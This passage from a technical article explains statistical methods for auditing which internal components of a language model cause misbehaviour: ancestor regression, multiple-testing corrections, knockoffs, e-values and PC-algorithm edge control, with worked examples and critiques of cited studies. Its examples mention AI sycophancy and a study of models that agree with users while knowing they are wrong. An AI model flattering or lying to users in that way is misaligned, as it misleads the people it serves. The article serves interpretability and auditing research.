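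3. adds the ancestors of every ancestor, until nothing changes
4. looks for loops, in which a variable has become its own ancestor, and lowers the level for the variables involved until the loops disappear.

CRAN's *Ancestor Regression*, the web page for the method's R package, illustrates the third step with 5,000 simulated records of five variables, A to E, with exponential noise. The direct test of A as an ancestor of E has a p-value of 0.80. But the tests of A as an ancestor of B (p = 10⁻⁷) and of B as an ancestor of E (p = 0.00014) are both significant, so the algorithm adds A to the ancestors of E. This step matters to an auditor because indirect ancestors are harder to detect than parents.

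The third step cannot raise the family-wise error rate, because if every claim from the tests is true, every claim that follows from them is also true. It can raise the FDR, however, because if the algorithm wrongly names one component as an ancestor of the score, it can add all of that component's ancestors to the list, and these may be wrong too.

Loops in the inferred ancestor relations provide a test of the assumed causal model, a linear SEM without loops. Suppose the corrected p-values are 10⁻⁶ for X as an ancestor of Y and 10⁻³ for Y as an ancestor of X. The model allows at most one of these claims, so the algorithm drops the weaker one by lowering the significance level to 10⁻³. That level is also a p-value for the hypothesis that the data come from such a model. A small value is evidence of hidden variables, nonlinear effects or non-additive noise.

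An auditor of a language model can add a stricter check, because the layer order rules out many of the possible claims in advance. With 100 components and a score, 5,050 of the 10,100 tests are for an effect of one variable on another that comes before it or is in the same layer. About 250 of these should have an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 by chance. If many more do, the p-values for the forward direction are unreliable too.

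### Error rates compared with LiNGAM

Schultheiss and Bühlmann tested the method on simulated linear models with six variables and an average of six arrows. They drew 1,000 random set-ups and generated between 100 and a million records from each. The noise terms came from a mixture of uniform, Laplace, Gaussian and moderately heavy-tailed distributions. When they looked for the ancestors of the fourth variable, the family-wise error rate stayed within the 5% limit at every sample size.

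Ancestor regression was then compared with LiNGAM on estimating all the ancestors in each network. With only one Gaussian noise term, which LiNGAM allows, ancestor regression found almost all the ancestors without false claims once the sample was large enough. LiNGAM needed far fewer records to reach this result but had no such control over its errors. An auditor who can tolerate a somewhat higher error rate might prefer LiNGAM in this case.

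When two variables joined by an arrow both had Gaussian noise, LiNGAM produced at least one false claim in about 40% of the set-ups, and more data did not help. This is because LiNGAM always outputs a causal order, even when the data do not determine one. Ancestor regression stayed within its error limit but could not detect about 14% of the ancestral connections, because all the noise terms that might have revealed them were Gaussian.

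Noise that is close to Gaussian causes similar trouble in finite samples, as Ni (2026) also warns in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*. When Schultheiss and Bühlmann used noise with a Gaussian component that made up 75% of its variance, 10,000 records were not enough to keep LiNGAM's error rate low. Ancestor regression lost much of its power, but its error rate stayed under control.

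LiNGAM is no longer the most accurate method of its type. *Learning Non-Gaussian SEMs with Conditional Risk* (Shah, Birmpa and Morrison, 2026) describes a method that recovers simulated models more accurately by fitting each variable with a loss function that matches its noise distribution. But an auditor can't infer from better average accuracy how many of the named components are likely to be wrong.

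Few methods limit false claims. In *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings*, Wang, Kolar and Drton (2023) test the possible causal orders and keep every order that their test doesn't reject. If the noise is Gaussian, the resulting set is still valid but gives almost no information. They applied the method to the daily stock returns of 12 industries and kept about 10,600 of the 479 million possible orders. A version of LiNGAM had chosen a single order, in which the chemicals industry has no effect on manufacturing. The 90% confidence set for that effect, which allows for uncertainty about the order, included zero, values from 0.27 to 0.41 and values from 0.98 to 1.09. For linear Gaussian models, Jahn and colleagues bound the FDR of a whole graph under a weak form of faithfulness.

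### A trial on protein measurements

For a harder test on real data, Schultheiss and Bühlmann used well-known single-cell measurements of 11 proteins and lipids that carry signals inside immune cells. The data cover eight experimental conditions, with 707 to 913 cells in each. Biologists' consensus network of how these molecules affect one another allows a rough check of the answers.

The test of model fit rejected the linear model in most conditions. After correction for the eight tests, all but one of the p-values were below 0.04, and the smallest was 3 × 10⁻¹². The ancestors the method found also varied widely between conditions.

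Seven of the nine ancestral links examined in the best-fitting condition, which had 723 cells, agreed with the consensus network or with an earlier statistical analysis, at least in the direction of influence. The other two started from the protein JNK. One, from JNK to the protein PKC, had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶, yet both references have the influence running from PKC to JNK. The part of the graph that contained JNK also showed the strongest signs of violating the model.

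The consensus network may contain mistakes, so this does not prove an error. But when the model fits badly, a tiny p-value is not a reliable sign that the direction is right. The p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the linear model were true and the component were not an ancestor. It can therefore be tiny because the linear model is false, even if the component is not an ancestor.

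### Why a yes-or-no label defeats the test

The test has no power at all if the behaviour score is a yes-or-no label. Suppose Y is 1 when a judge flags an answer and 0 otherwise. Then for any function f,

f(Y) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)]Y

This is a straight line in Y, so the regression fits it perfectly with Y alone and gives every component a coefficient of zero, whether or not the component drives the behaviour. If the regression includes an intercept, the residuals are also zero and each z becomes zero divided by zero, so any number the software prints is rounding error.

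An auditor could easily misread this result as evidence that the components don't contribute to the misbehaviour. Collecting more records, changing f or recoding the label doesn't help. Wang and colleagues describe a related limitation of their test, which checks for dependence between a regression's residuals and functions of its predictors. If the function is linear, the result is always exactly zero.

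Three levels are not always enough either. If a judge codes answers as −1 for disagreement, 0 for neutral and 1 for agreement, and the scores average zero, then Y³ = Y and the cube is again linear in Y. The 0–6 scale avoids this exact problem, but if nearly all answers fall on two levels, the cube will be close to linear and the test will have little power.

The logit difference and the judges' log-odds are continuous, so they avoid the problem. If only a yes-or-no judge is available, the auditor can sample ten answers to each prompt and use the share that the judge flags, which has 11 possible values. The auditor then has to read the components' values from the prompt.

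LiNGAM assumes continuous noise in every variable, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem. *Combining Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model with Logistic Regression Model* (2018) extends it to tables with both continuous and discrete columns. For most audits, it is simpler to use the fact that the label comes after the components.

### When the score comes last

If the auditor reads every component before the model writes its answer, the direction is already known, and ordinary regression can test for both direct and total effects with much more power. In the two-variable example with uniform X and Gaussian N, regressing Y on X gives a z centred on √n, compared with 0.15√n for ancestor regression, which therefore needs about 44 times as many records for the same strength of evidence. If both variables are Gaussian, ancestor regression cannot detect the effect however many records there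 are, but ordinary regression works as well as before. The auditor can also use a yes-or-no label as the outcome, although the linear equation is then an approximation and logistic regression will usually fit better.

When a model is scored on several behaviours, an indirect effect can look like a direct one. Suppose a component makes answers warmer, and warmth makes the model agree more. Regressing agreement on the components will then suggest a direct arrow from the component to agreement. Shojaie and Chen (2024) prove in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings* that such false arrows arise whenever one outcome passes on an effect to another. These arrows are harmless if the auditor only wants to find ancestors, because the component does lie upstream of agreement.

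Adding warmth as a predictor, the obvious remedy, can make the problem worse. If agreement and the component each cause warmth, then warmth is a collider, and adjusting for it can lead the auditor to name a component that isn't an ancestor of agreement. When looking for ancestors of one score, it is better to leave the other scores out of the regression.

In their basic form, both kinds of regression need more rows than columns. When the order is known, *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2009) avoids this requirement with lasso penalties, which set small weights to zero. Neither kind protects against unrecorded common causes.

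### Using part of the order

Ancestor regression is still useful when the auditor knows only part of the order. For example, the auditor may know that the components come before both warmth and agreement, but not which of the two scores affects the other. *Ancestor regression in structural vector autoregressive models* (Schultheiss, Ulmer and Bühlmann, 2025) suggests how to use such knowledge. The auditor first regresses both scores on the components, then cubes the residual of one score and runs the test on the residuals alone.

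The order of these steps matters because cubing mixes the components' influence with the noise, and a linear regression can then no longer remove all of that influence. Suppose Y = X + N + C, where X is uniform and N is Gaussian as before, and C is Gaussian with a variance of 4 and is known to come first. If the auditor cubes Y without first removing C, the test needs about 39 times as many records. The auditor can remove only variables that certainly come before the others. A variable whose place is uncertain has to stay in the regression.

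The paper mainly extends this idea to time series, which violate the assumption that the rows are independent. The extended model lets each variable depend on earlier values of all the variables and on current values of the others. To test for effects at a given delay, the method removes the influence of everything before that point, then applies f to what is left of the target. Since a later value can't affect an earlier one, effects that act only across time are easier to detect than simultaneous ones, and the test can find them even when the noise is Gaussian.

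On 298 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, the method found that an eruption's duration affects the wait that follows (p = 0.0005) and not the reverse (p = 0.51), as expected. On weekly dairy prices, it found an effect of butter prices on cheddar prices, although the price of milk may well drive both. A hidden common cause should produce apparent effects in both directions, but only one was significant. Schultheiss and colleagues acknowledge that with 522 weeks of data they could easily have missed the effect in the other direction.

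Using one row per prompt is safer than using one row per token, even though it leaves the auditor with far fewer rows. Single-token rows would require treating the conversation as a time series, and the time-series extension assumes that influence reaches back a fixed number of steps and that the process behaves the same way throughout. Neither assumption suits a language model well, because attention heads can retrieve information from anywhere in the conversation, and a question and its answer are different kinds of text.

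## Controlling false discoveries among many components

If an auditor tests 1,000 components that have no effect on the behaviour score, each at the 5% level, about 50 will look significant. Now suppose 20 of the 1,000 do affect the score, and the test detects each of them with 80% probability. The auditor will then name about 16 real causes and 49 inert components (5% of the other 980), so about three-quarters of the list will be wrong. Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study of a dead salmon, which the experimenters presented as an argument for correcting for multiple comparisons.

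### Three procedures

The usual corrections start with one p-value per component, sorted from smallest to largest. They differ in how small each p-value must be to count as a discovery. Let m be the number of tests.

Holm's method, which ancestor regression uses, keeps the family-wise error rate at or below a level α:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, until the last is compared with α.
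2. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold and name every component before it.

To see why this works, suppose m₀ of the components are inert. By the time the method reaches the first inert one, it has accepted at most m − m₀ others, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false claim therefore requires at least one of the m₀ inert components to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less. The chance of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

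Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the FDR to a level q instead:

1. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with kq/m.
2. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and name the first k components.

An auditor who tests m components and names every one with a p-value up to t should expect at most mt false claims. If t = kq/m and the auditor names k components, that limit is kq, or a share q of the k claims.

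The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is the same except that it first divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For ten tests the sum is 2.93.

Here are the three sets of thresholds for ten p-values at a level of 0.1:

| Rank | p-value | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0111 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
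| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0143 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0167 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.0200 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.0250 | 0.07 | 0.0239 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.0333 | 0.08 | 0.0273 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.0500 | 0.09 | 0.0307 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.1000 | 0.10 | 0.0341 |

Holm's method stops at the fourth p-value and makes three discoveries. Benjamini-Hochberg makes five, because it finds the largest p-value under its own threshold, here the fifth, and counts that one and all smaller ones as discoveries. It would therefore still make five if the fourth were 0.0405, just over its threshold. Benjamini-Yekutieli makes one.

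### Dependence between the tests

Holm's method and the Benjamini-Yekutieli method keep their guarantees under any dependence between the tests. The original proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg method covered independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a kind of positive dependence in which, roughly, a small p-value for one inert component never makes the other p-values tend to be larger. The paper also introduced the more cautious Benjamini-Yekutieli method for all other cases.

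An auditor's p-values will often satisfy neither independence nor positive dependence. For example, if two components have a correlation of 0.8 and the auditor regresses the score on both, the estimates of their weights have a correlation of −0.8, because raising one weight and lowering the other changes the fit very little. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) note in *Panning for Gold* that p-values from regression generally satisfy neither condition. They add that the FDR of Benjamini-Hochberg usually stays below its nominal level anyway, but the share of false claims in any one list can be far from the average.

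The FDR is an average over audits, so the share of false claims in a single audit can be far from it. For example, if an audit tests 1,000 inert latents that are exact copies of one another, they all have the same p-value. At a level of 0.1, Benjamini-Hochberg selects all 1,000 whenever that p-value is 0.1 or less. On average, nine audits in ten then produce an empty list and one produces 1,000 false claims, which gives an FDR of 10%. Holm's method at the same level would select all 1,000 in one audit in 10,000.

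The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction slowly gets stricter as the number of tests grows. Its divisor is 5.2 for 100 components and about 15 for two million latents.

Benjamini-Hochberg's weaker guarantee is enough for a first filter, because the exact tests that follow can remove false positives. A list that won't be tested further needs Benjamini-Yekutieli or Holm.

### When to limit the family-wise error rate

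Holm's method is the better choice when even one wrongly named component would do serious harm, for example if engineers will disable every named component in a deployed chatbot. It also suits lists that people will pick from. Suppose an auditor finds 50 latents at an FDR of 10% and publishes the five with the most striking labels. All five could be false without exceeding the limit, since five is 10% of 50. Holm's method limits the chance of any false claim in the full list, so the same limit covers whichever five the auditor publishes.

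Benjamini and Hochberg point out that the false discovery rate (FDR) equals the family-wise error rate when no component has any effect on the misbehaviour. In that case, an audit that controls the FDR at 10% will return an empty list at least nine times in ten.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, chose Holm's method because a person would interpret each significant latent. They gave the language model GPT-2 small 300 sentences in which one of two named people hands the other an object, and the model had to name the recipient. It failed on 61. They then compared the activity of 24,576 latents on the failed and successful prompts. At the 5% level, the smallest p-value had to be below about 0.000002, and 146 latents passed.

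Those 146 latents were far from being 146 separate causes, because their association with failure came largely from one word in the prompt. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. The strongest latent, whose label refers to cryptographic keys, barely activated on any other object. Without the keys prompts, only five latents passed, although the test was also weaker with so few failures left. Removing the strongest latent's contribution on the keys prompts didn't improve accuracy, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis on five random sets of prompts, that latent ranked first in only one. Holm's method could not rule out this problem because it only screens out chance associations, and the association with failure was real.

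### Knockoffs

All these procedures depend on correct p-values, but p-values can be badly wrong. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 records and 200 variables. A variable with no effect had a p-value below 5% in about 17% to 19% of runs, and below 0.1% in about 2%. Raising the numbers to 5,000 records and 2,000 variables made no difference. An auditor who uses logistic regression therefore needs many more records than components before applying any correction.

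Candès and colleagues' method, Model-X knockoffs, needs no p-values. It adds a fake copy of every component to the data and uses the fakes to estimate how many real components look important by chance.

A component counts as null if it carries no further information about the score once all the other components are known. A null component can still be an ancestor of the score, as when an early component affects the score only through a late one and both are in the table. When the score comes last, knockoffs therefore test for its parents. They can find more distant ancestors only if the table leaves out the components in between, as when it covers a single layer and omits the later ones.

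The fakes, or knockoffs, must have two properties. Swapping any set of components with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, and the auditor must generate the knockoffs without looking at the score. For Gaussian components with covariance matrix Σ, the first property holds if the components and knockoffs together are Gaussian with covariance matrix

[ Σ, Σ − S ; Σ − S, Σ ]

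where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks and S is a diagonal matrix small enough to keep the whole matrix valid. Take two components with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The diagonal entries of S can then be 0.4, if they are equal. Each knockoff has a correlation of 0.8 with the other component, just as the original does, and of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 with its own original. If the two components had a correlation of 0.99, each knockoff would have a correlation of 0.98 with its original, and the method could hardly tell them apart. Strongly correlated components therefore cost the method much of its power.

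The auditor next fits a lasso regression of the score on the originals and knockoffs together, and computes for each component

W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|

where b_j is the weight on the original and b̃_j the weight on its knockoff. Swapping the two columns reverses the sign of W_j. For a null component the swap changes nothing about the distribution of the data, so a nonzero W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many null components have large positive ones.

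The knockoff+ rule names every component with W_j ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t > 0 among the sizes of the W values for which

(1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

Suppose ten components have W values of 3.1, 2.7, 2.2, 1.9, 1.6, 1.2, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.1, and q is 0.2. At t = 1.2, six values are at least 1.2 and none is −1.2 or lower, so the ratio is 1/6, or 0.17. At t = 1.1 the ratio rises to 2/6, and it stays above 0.2 for every smaller t, so the rule names the six components. Because the ratio's numerator is at least 1, any list that knockoff+ returns must have at least 1/q components, which is ten at an FDR of 10%.

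The guarantee holds for any number of records and any relationship between the components and the score, even if the score is a yes-or-no label, provided that the records are independent. But the auditor has to know the distribution of the components. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, proved that the FDR can exceed its limit by an amount that depends on the error in the estimated distribution of each variable given the others. Their bound covers the worst case, so the actual excess may be much smaller. Recording activations takes little compute and doesn't need a judge, so the auditor can estimate the distribution from far more prompts than it would be practical to score.

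### The Pythia study

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to sparse-autoencoder latents. The data were layer-3 activations from Pythia-70M, a small open language model, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Of the 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. He generated Gaussian knockoffs, fitted a penalised logistic regression to the reviews' positive or negative labels, and applied knockoff+ at an FDR of 10%. The resulting threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed.

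The labels came from people, not from Pythia. The null hypothesis for each latent is that it carries no information about the human label beyond what the other 511 latents carry. This null can be false for a latent that represents sentiment, even if nothing later in the network uses that latent. To study a misbehaviour, an auditor would have to replace the human label with a score of the model's own output. Even then, selection would show association rather than causation, as Enkhbayar acknowledges.

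The FDR guarantee is also in doubt. The paper presents the method as not assuming normality, but the knockoffs come from a Gaussian approximation. The guarantee requires that swapping a latent with its knockoff leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. One of the top ten latents was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, while a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so swapping those two columns would visibly change the data and violate this requirement.

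It is unclear how much this matters. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested knockoffs that, like these, match only means and covariances. Those knockoffs controlled the FDR for mixtures of Gaussians and for simulated genetic data, but not for heavy-tailed variables or for a sparse design in which 30 of 100 variables were active in each record. *Multivariate rank via entropic optimal transport* (2021) confirmed that such knockoffs fail for heavy-tailed variables, but found that they controlled the FDR in a sparse setting. Newer methods such as *DiffKnock* (2025) generate knockoffs with a diffusion model, which can learn distributions that are far from Gaussian.

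*Deep Knockoffs* also describes a check that an auditor could run with little compute. The auditor keeps the real table of activations, invents a score that depends on 30 chosen latents, runs the whole procedure, and counts the false selections. Averaging the share of false selections over many repeats shows whether the limit holds for the latents in the table. Enkhbayar does not report such a check, and reports only one random draw of knockoffs.

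Several of the paper's other claims go further than its numbers allow:

- It concludes that about 75% of the latents it examined carry no signal. The FDR limits false selections and says nothing about misses, so an unselected latent may still be relevant.
- It reports that the average W of the selected latents is 5.40 times the average size of the rest, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 1.79. But W is what it selected on. Taking the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise gives a ratio of about 2.0 and a Cohen's d of about 2.7.
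- It treats latents with strongly negative W as misleading. Null latents produce negative values by chance, and the threshold relies on them to do so.

The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is on the same sentences that Enkhbayar used to fit it, so it says little about new ones.

### Choosing and testing on the same records

Enkhbayar first narrowed 32,768 latents to 512 using only their activations. This may have discarded relevant latents, but it did not favour those that happened to match the labels. Choosing components by their relationship with the score, by contrast, favours those that match it by chance.

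The p-values of the 1,000 inert components are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the ten smallest will be roughly 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.010. If the auditor shortlists those ten and applies Holm's method to them at the 5% level, all ten pass, even though none has any effect. Applied to all 1,000, the method would have required a p-value of 0.00005 or less, and usually no component would have passed. The error comes from shortlisting components for their small p-values, because a shortlisted inert component's p-value is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

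Sample splitting avoids the bias that comes from choosing and testing components on the same records. The auditor chooses the ten components on one half of the records, then tests them on the other half and corrects for only ten tests. Completions of the same prompt must all go into the same half, and so should prompts built from the same template. Otherwise, chance patterns in the first half will carry over to the second. The auditor must also make every other choice that depends on the score, such as which layer to examine or which judge to use, before looking at the second half.

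Splitting the records makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose one of the 1,000 components has a real effect that would give an average z of 4 on the full table. Holm's method on all 1,000 tests would find it about 48% of the time. On half the records, the average z falls to 2.8, so the component makes the shortlist of ten about 60% of the time and then passes the second test about half the time, or about 30% overall. If the auditor has a p-value for every candidate, correcting for all of them is better. Splitting is for choices that can't be written down as a list of tests, such as those made by reading latents' labels. Other methods adjust the p-values for a known selection rule, but Candès and colleagues note that these rely heavily on assumptions about how the score depends on the components.

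Correcting only the significant results is a milder form of the same mistake. If a researcher drops every result with a p-value above 0.05 and applies Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% to the rest, they all pass, because the largest p-value is already within its threshold of 0.05. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) ran such a check on 30 headline results and left out two marginal tests that had not reached significance. All 30 passed, as was almost certain, but their p-values were below 0.001, so they would also have passed in a family of up to 1,500 tests.

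*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which studies a mechanism shared by sycophancy and lying, handles this better. It corrects for multiple testing across all 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of intervention, including the failures, and 14 remain significant at the 5% level. The tests evaluate whole interventions, so the correction does not limit false claims about individual attention heads.

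### Error control for interventions

A valid list of associated latents may still be a poor list of latents to intervene on. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected latents in four language models using importance tests with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction on 7,063 prompts, then measured effects using 1,755 others. The typical effect of a small change in a selected latent's activity, estimated from gradients, was only 3% to 5% of what a regression on that activity predicted.

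When Guo and colleagues removed a latent, the regressions also predicted the sign of the resulting change correctly in only 17% to 35% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 91% to 97% for gradients. A prediction of zero counted as wrong, and many latents were active only at positions that the regression did not read. In three of the four models, latents chosen by gradient-based attribution had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by the corrected tests.

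Guo and colleagues give a general reason for the gap. Records show how a model responds to the variation in activations that ordinary prompts produce, but an edit along one latent's direction usually moves the activations to values that no recorded prompt produced. Two models could therefore match on every record and still respond to the edit in opposite ways. Guo and colleagues still consider association tests useful for finding candidates.

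One response is to apply the error control to the interventions themselves. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, compares the model's output with and without each latent and summarises the evidence as an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the latent is inert. For an inert latent, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5%. The e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and selects the first k latents, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kα). Its guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests, and the researcher can stop collecting data at any point without invalidating it. Asiaee provides confidence intervals for the size of an intervention's effect that also remain valid whenever the researcher stops.

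Khera tested 89 latents in GPT-2 small at an FDR of 5%, using the same kind of recipient-naming task as Moghadasi and Ghaderi, and found six. Each must have had an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs found none on the same data, but this counts against them less than it seems to. At 5%, the knockoff+ rule selects either at least 20 latents or none, so it could not have reported only six, however strong the evidence.

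*Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) uses knockoffs to decide which input variables matter and to prune a network's weights, but does not test components inside a language model. Khera's six latents are the closest so far to a list of a language model's components with a limit on false causal claims, but they concern a grammatical task, not a misbehaviour.

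## Learning the whole causal graph with false-discovery control

A list of the components upstream of a misbehaviour does not show how they are connected. In the earlier sycophancy example, the list would include both the early component and the late one, but it would not show that the late component relays part of the early one's influence. An auditor who wants to repair the model needs to know this, because a relay may also carry signals unrelated to the misbehaviour, and disabling it could do wider damage. A causal graph shows which components start an effect and which pass it on.

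If every variable's position in the layer order is known, regressing each variable on its predecessors gives the graph. Otherwise, a common approach is to infer the graph from independence tests. Much of the work on limiting false edges builds on one such method, the PC algorithm.

### The PC algorithm

Suppose two early components, E₁ and E₂, vary independently. Both affect a late component L, which is the only direct cause of the score Y:

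- E₁ = N₁ and E₂ = N₂
- L = E₁ + E₂ + N₃
- Y = L + N₄

Every noise term has a variance of 1. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, can recover this graph from the correlations alone:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge. Four variables give six edges.
2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are uncorrelated. Here that removes only E₁–E₂.
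3. For each remaining edge, hold one neighbour of either end fixed, and remove the edge if the correlation disappears. E₁ and Y have a correlation of 0.5, which is the product of the correlations between E₁ and L (0.58) and between L and Y (0.87). Nothing is left once L is fixed, so E₁–Y goes, and E₂–Y goes for the same reason.
4. Repeat with two neighbours fixed, then three, until no variable has enough neighbours left. Here this removes nothing more.
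5. Find pairs of unconnected variables that share a neighbour. If the pair was independent without holding that neighbour fixed, the neighbour is a collider. E₁ and E₂ were, so the arrows are E₁ → L ← E₂.
6. Orient any other edge whose direction now follows. An arrow from Y to L would make L a collider between E₁ and Y, but those two were independent only with L fixed. The arrow must therefore run from L to Y.

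The finished graph shows that L is a relay, since both early components reach the score only through it.

With real records, no correlation is exactly zero, so the algorithm needs a test. For Gaussian data the usual choice is Fisher's z-test. If r is the correlation between two variables with s others held fixed, and there are n records, then

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] × √(n − s − 3)

is approximately standard normal when the true correlation is zero. With 500 records, one variable fixed and r = 0.08, z is 1.79 and the p-value is 0.07. At the 5% level the algorithm would remove this edge, even though the dependence may be real but weak. A failure to detect dependence counts as independence.

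The algorithm saves time by removing an edge at the first independence it finds and by holding fixed only variables that are still neighbours. Either shortcut can turn one wrong result into several.

### Limiting the share of false edges

Testing many edges requires a correction for multiple tests, just as testing many components does. Li and Wang (2009), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the Association/Causality Structure*, give the example of a network of 100 genes with 150 true edges. Testing each possible edge at the 5% level would make 64% of the claimed edges false, even if the tests found 90% of the true ones.

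Their remedy gives each edge a single p-value, the largest from all the tests on that pair. If a pair has p-values of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.20 with three different sets of variables held fixed, its edge gets 0.20. This is cautious because if there is no edge, at least one of the sets should make the pair independent. The largest p-value can fall below 0.05 only if that set's p-value does, which happens at most 5% of the time. The algorithm passes these values to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and removes every edge that the procedure does not select.

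Li and Wang tried this on 48 simulated networks of 15 to 30 yes-or-no variables, with 500 records in each dataset. The FDR stayed below the 5% limit in all 48 networks, whereas it ranged from about 5% to 35% with the ordinary PC algorithm. However, the corrected version missed more true edges.

Li and Wang's proof is weaker than these results suggest. It assumes faithfulness and applies only as the number of records grows without limit, when the tests detect every real dependence. They note that with finite data, wrongly removing one edge early can leave false edges elsewhere. Armen and Tsamardinos (2011) found that estimates of the FDR for this kind of method were too cautious on most of the networks they tried, but that on some networks the methods could not keep the FDR below common limits.

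The proof also covers only which variables are connected, not the directions of the arrows. A later algorithm, PC-p, computes a p-value for each edge of the final, partly directed graph. A claim about an arrow depends on the results of many tests, so PC-p combines their p-values into an upper bound on the claim's p-value, then applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure to these bounds.

Some researchers consider false edges the lesser problem. *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) points out that in simulations even the basic PC algorithm can keep false edges below 10% with a suitable significance level, whereas missing edges are harder to avoid and distort later estimates of causal effects. However, the suitable level depends on the number of true edges, as Li and Wang explain, and an auditor doesn't know that number. Missing edges still matter, because an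 auditor who misses the edge between the early and late components would read the early one's whole influence on the score as direct.

### What counts as a false edge

Suppose the true graph is early → late → score, and the estimated graph is early → late ← score. Both estimated edges join the right pairs, so neither counts as a false connection. But the second edge is reversed, so the estimated graph shows the misbehaviour as a cause of the late component's activity.

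Taeb, Bühlmann and Chandrasekaran (2023), in *Model Selection over Partially Ordered Sets*, propose a measure that can catch such mistakes. They compare graphs by the dependences that each one implies between pairs of variables, with every possible set of other variables held fixed. An estimated graph Ĝ contains no false discovery if it implies no dependence that the true graph G lacks. Otherwise,

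false discovery = edges in Ĝ − edges in the largest common graph

where the largest common graph is the one with the most edges among those that imply no dependence missing from either Ĝ or G. Dividing by the number of edges in Ĝ gives the false share, and the FDR is its average.

In the example, the early component and the score are dependent in the estimated graph only when the late component is fixed, and in the chain only when nothing is fixed. A common graph can't imply either dependence, so it can keep only one of the two edges. The false discovery is 2 − 1 = 1, so half of the estimated graph is wrong.

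The measure does not penalise errors that no independence test could reveal. The fully reversed chain, early ← late ← score, is Markov equivalent to the true one, so it counts as perfect. If the true graph connects every pair of variables, it implies every possible dependence, so no estimate can contain a false discovery. The original three-variable sycophancy example is such a graph, so even an estimate in which the score drives both components would have an FDR of zero. Auditors therefore can't infer from a low FDR of this kind that the arrows point the right way.

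Taeb and colleagues also describe a procedure for limiting false discoveries. It repeatedly splits the records into halves, runs an existing graph learner on each half, and builds a graph one edge at a time for as long as enough halves support the next step. In simulations with ten variables and 100 half-samples, they aimed for an average of at most two false discoveries per graph. The procedure met that target and made fewer false discoveries than the same graph learner run on all the records, but it found fewer true connections.

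### How cancelling effects create a false edge

Jahn and colleagues give an example in which the PC algorithm adds a false edge even with unlimited data. With convenient weights, the equations are:

- X₁ = N₁
- X₂ = X₁ + N₂
- X₃ = −X₁ + X₂ + N₃
- X₄ = −X₁ + X₂ + N₄

The direct effect of X₁ on X₃ is −1, and its effect through X₂ is +1, so the two cancel. The same happens with X₄. Substituting gives X₃ = N₂ + N₃ and X₄ = N₂ + N₄. X₃ and X₄ have no arrow between them, but they are correlated because both contain N₂.

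The algorithm first removes the edges X₁–X₃ and X₁–X₄, because those pairs are uncorrelated. It then tests X₃ and X₄, whose correlation is 0.5 with nothing fixed and 0.33 with X₂ fixed. The correlation would be zero with both X₁ and X₂ fixed, because together they determine N₂. But X₁ is no longer a neighbour of either variable, so the algorithm never runs this test and keeps the false edge X₃–X₄. It also labels X₂ a collider, because X₁ and X₃ are independent when X₂ is not fixed, and so reverses the arrows from X₂ to X₃ and X₄.

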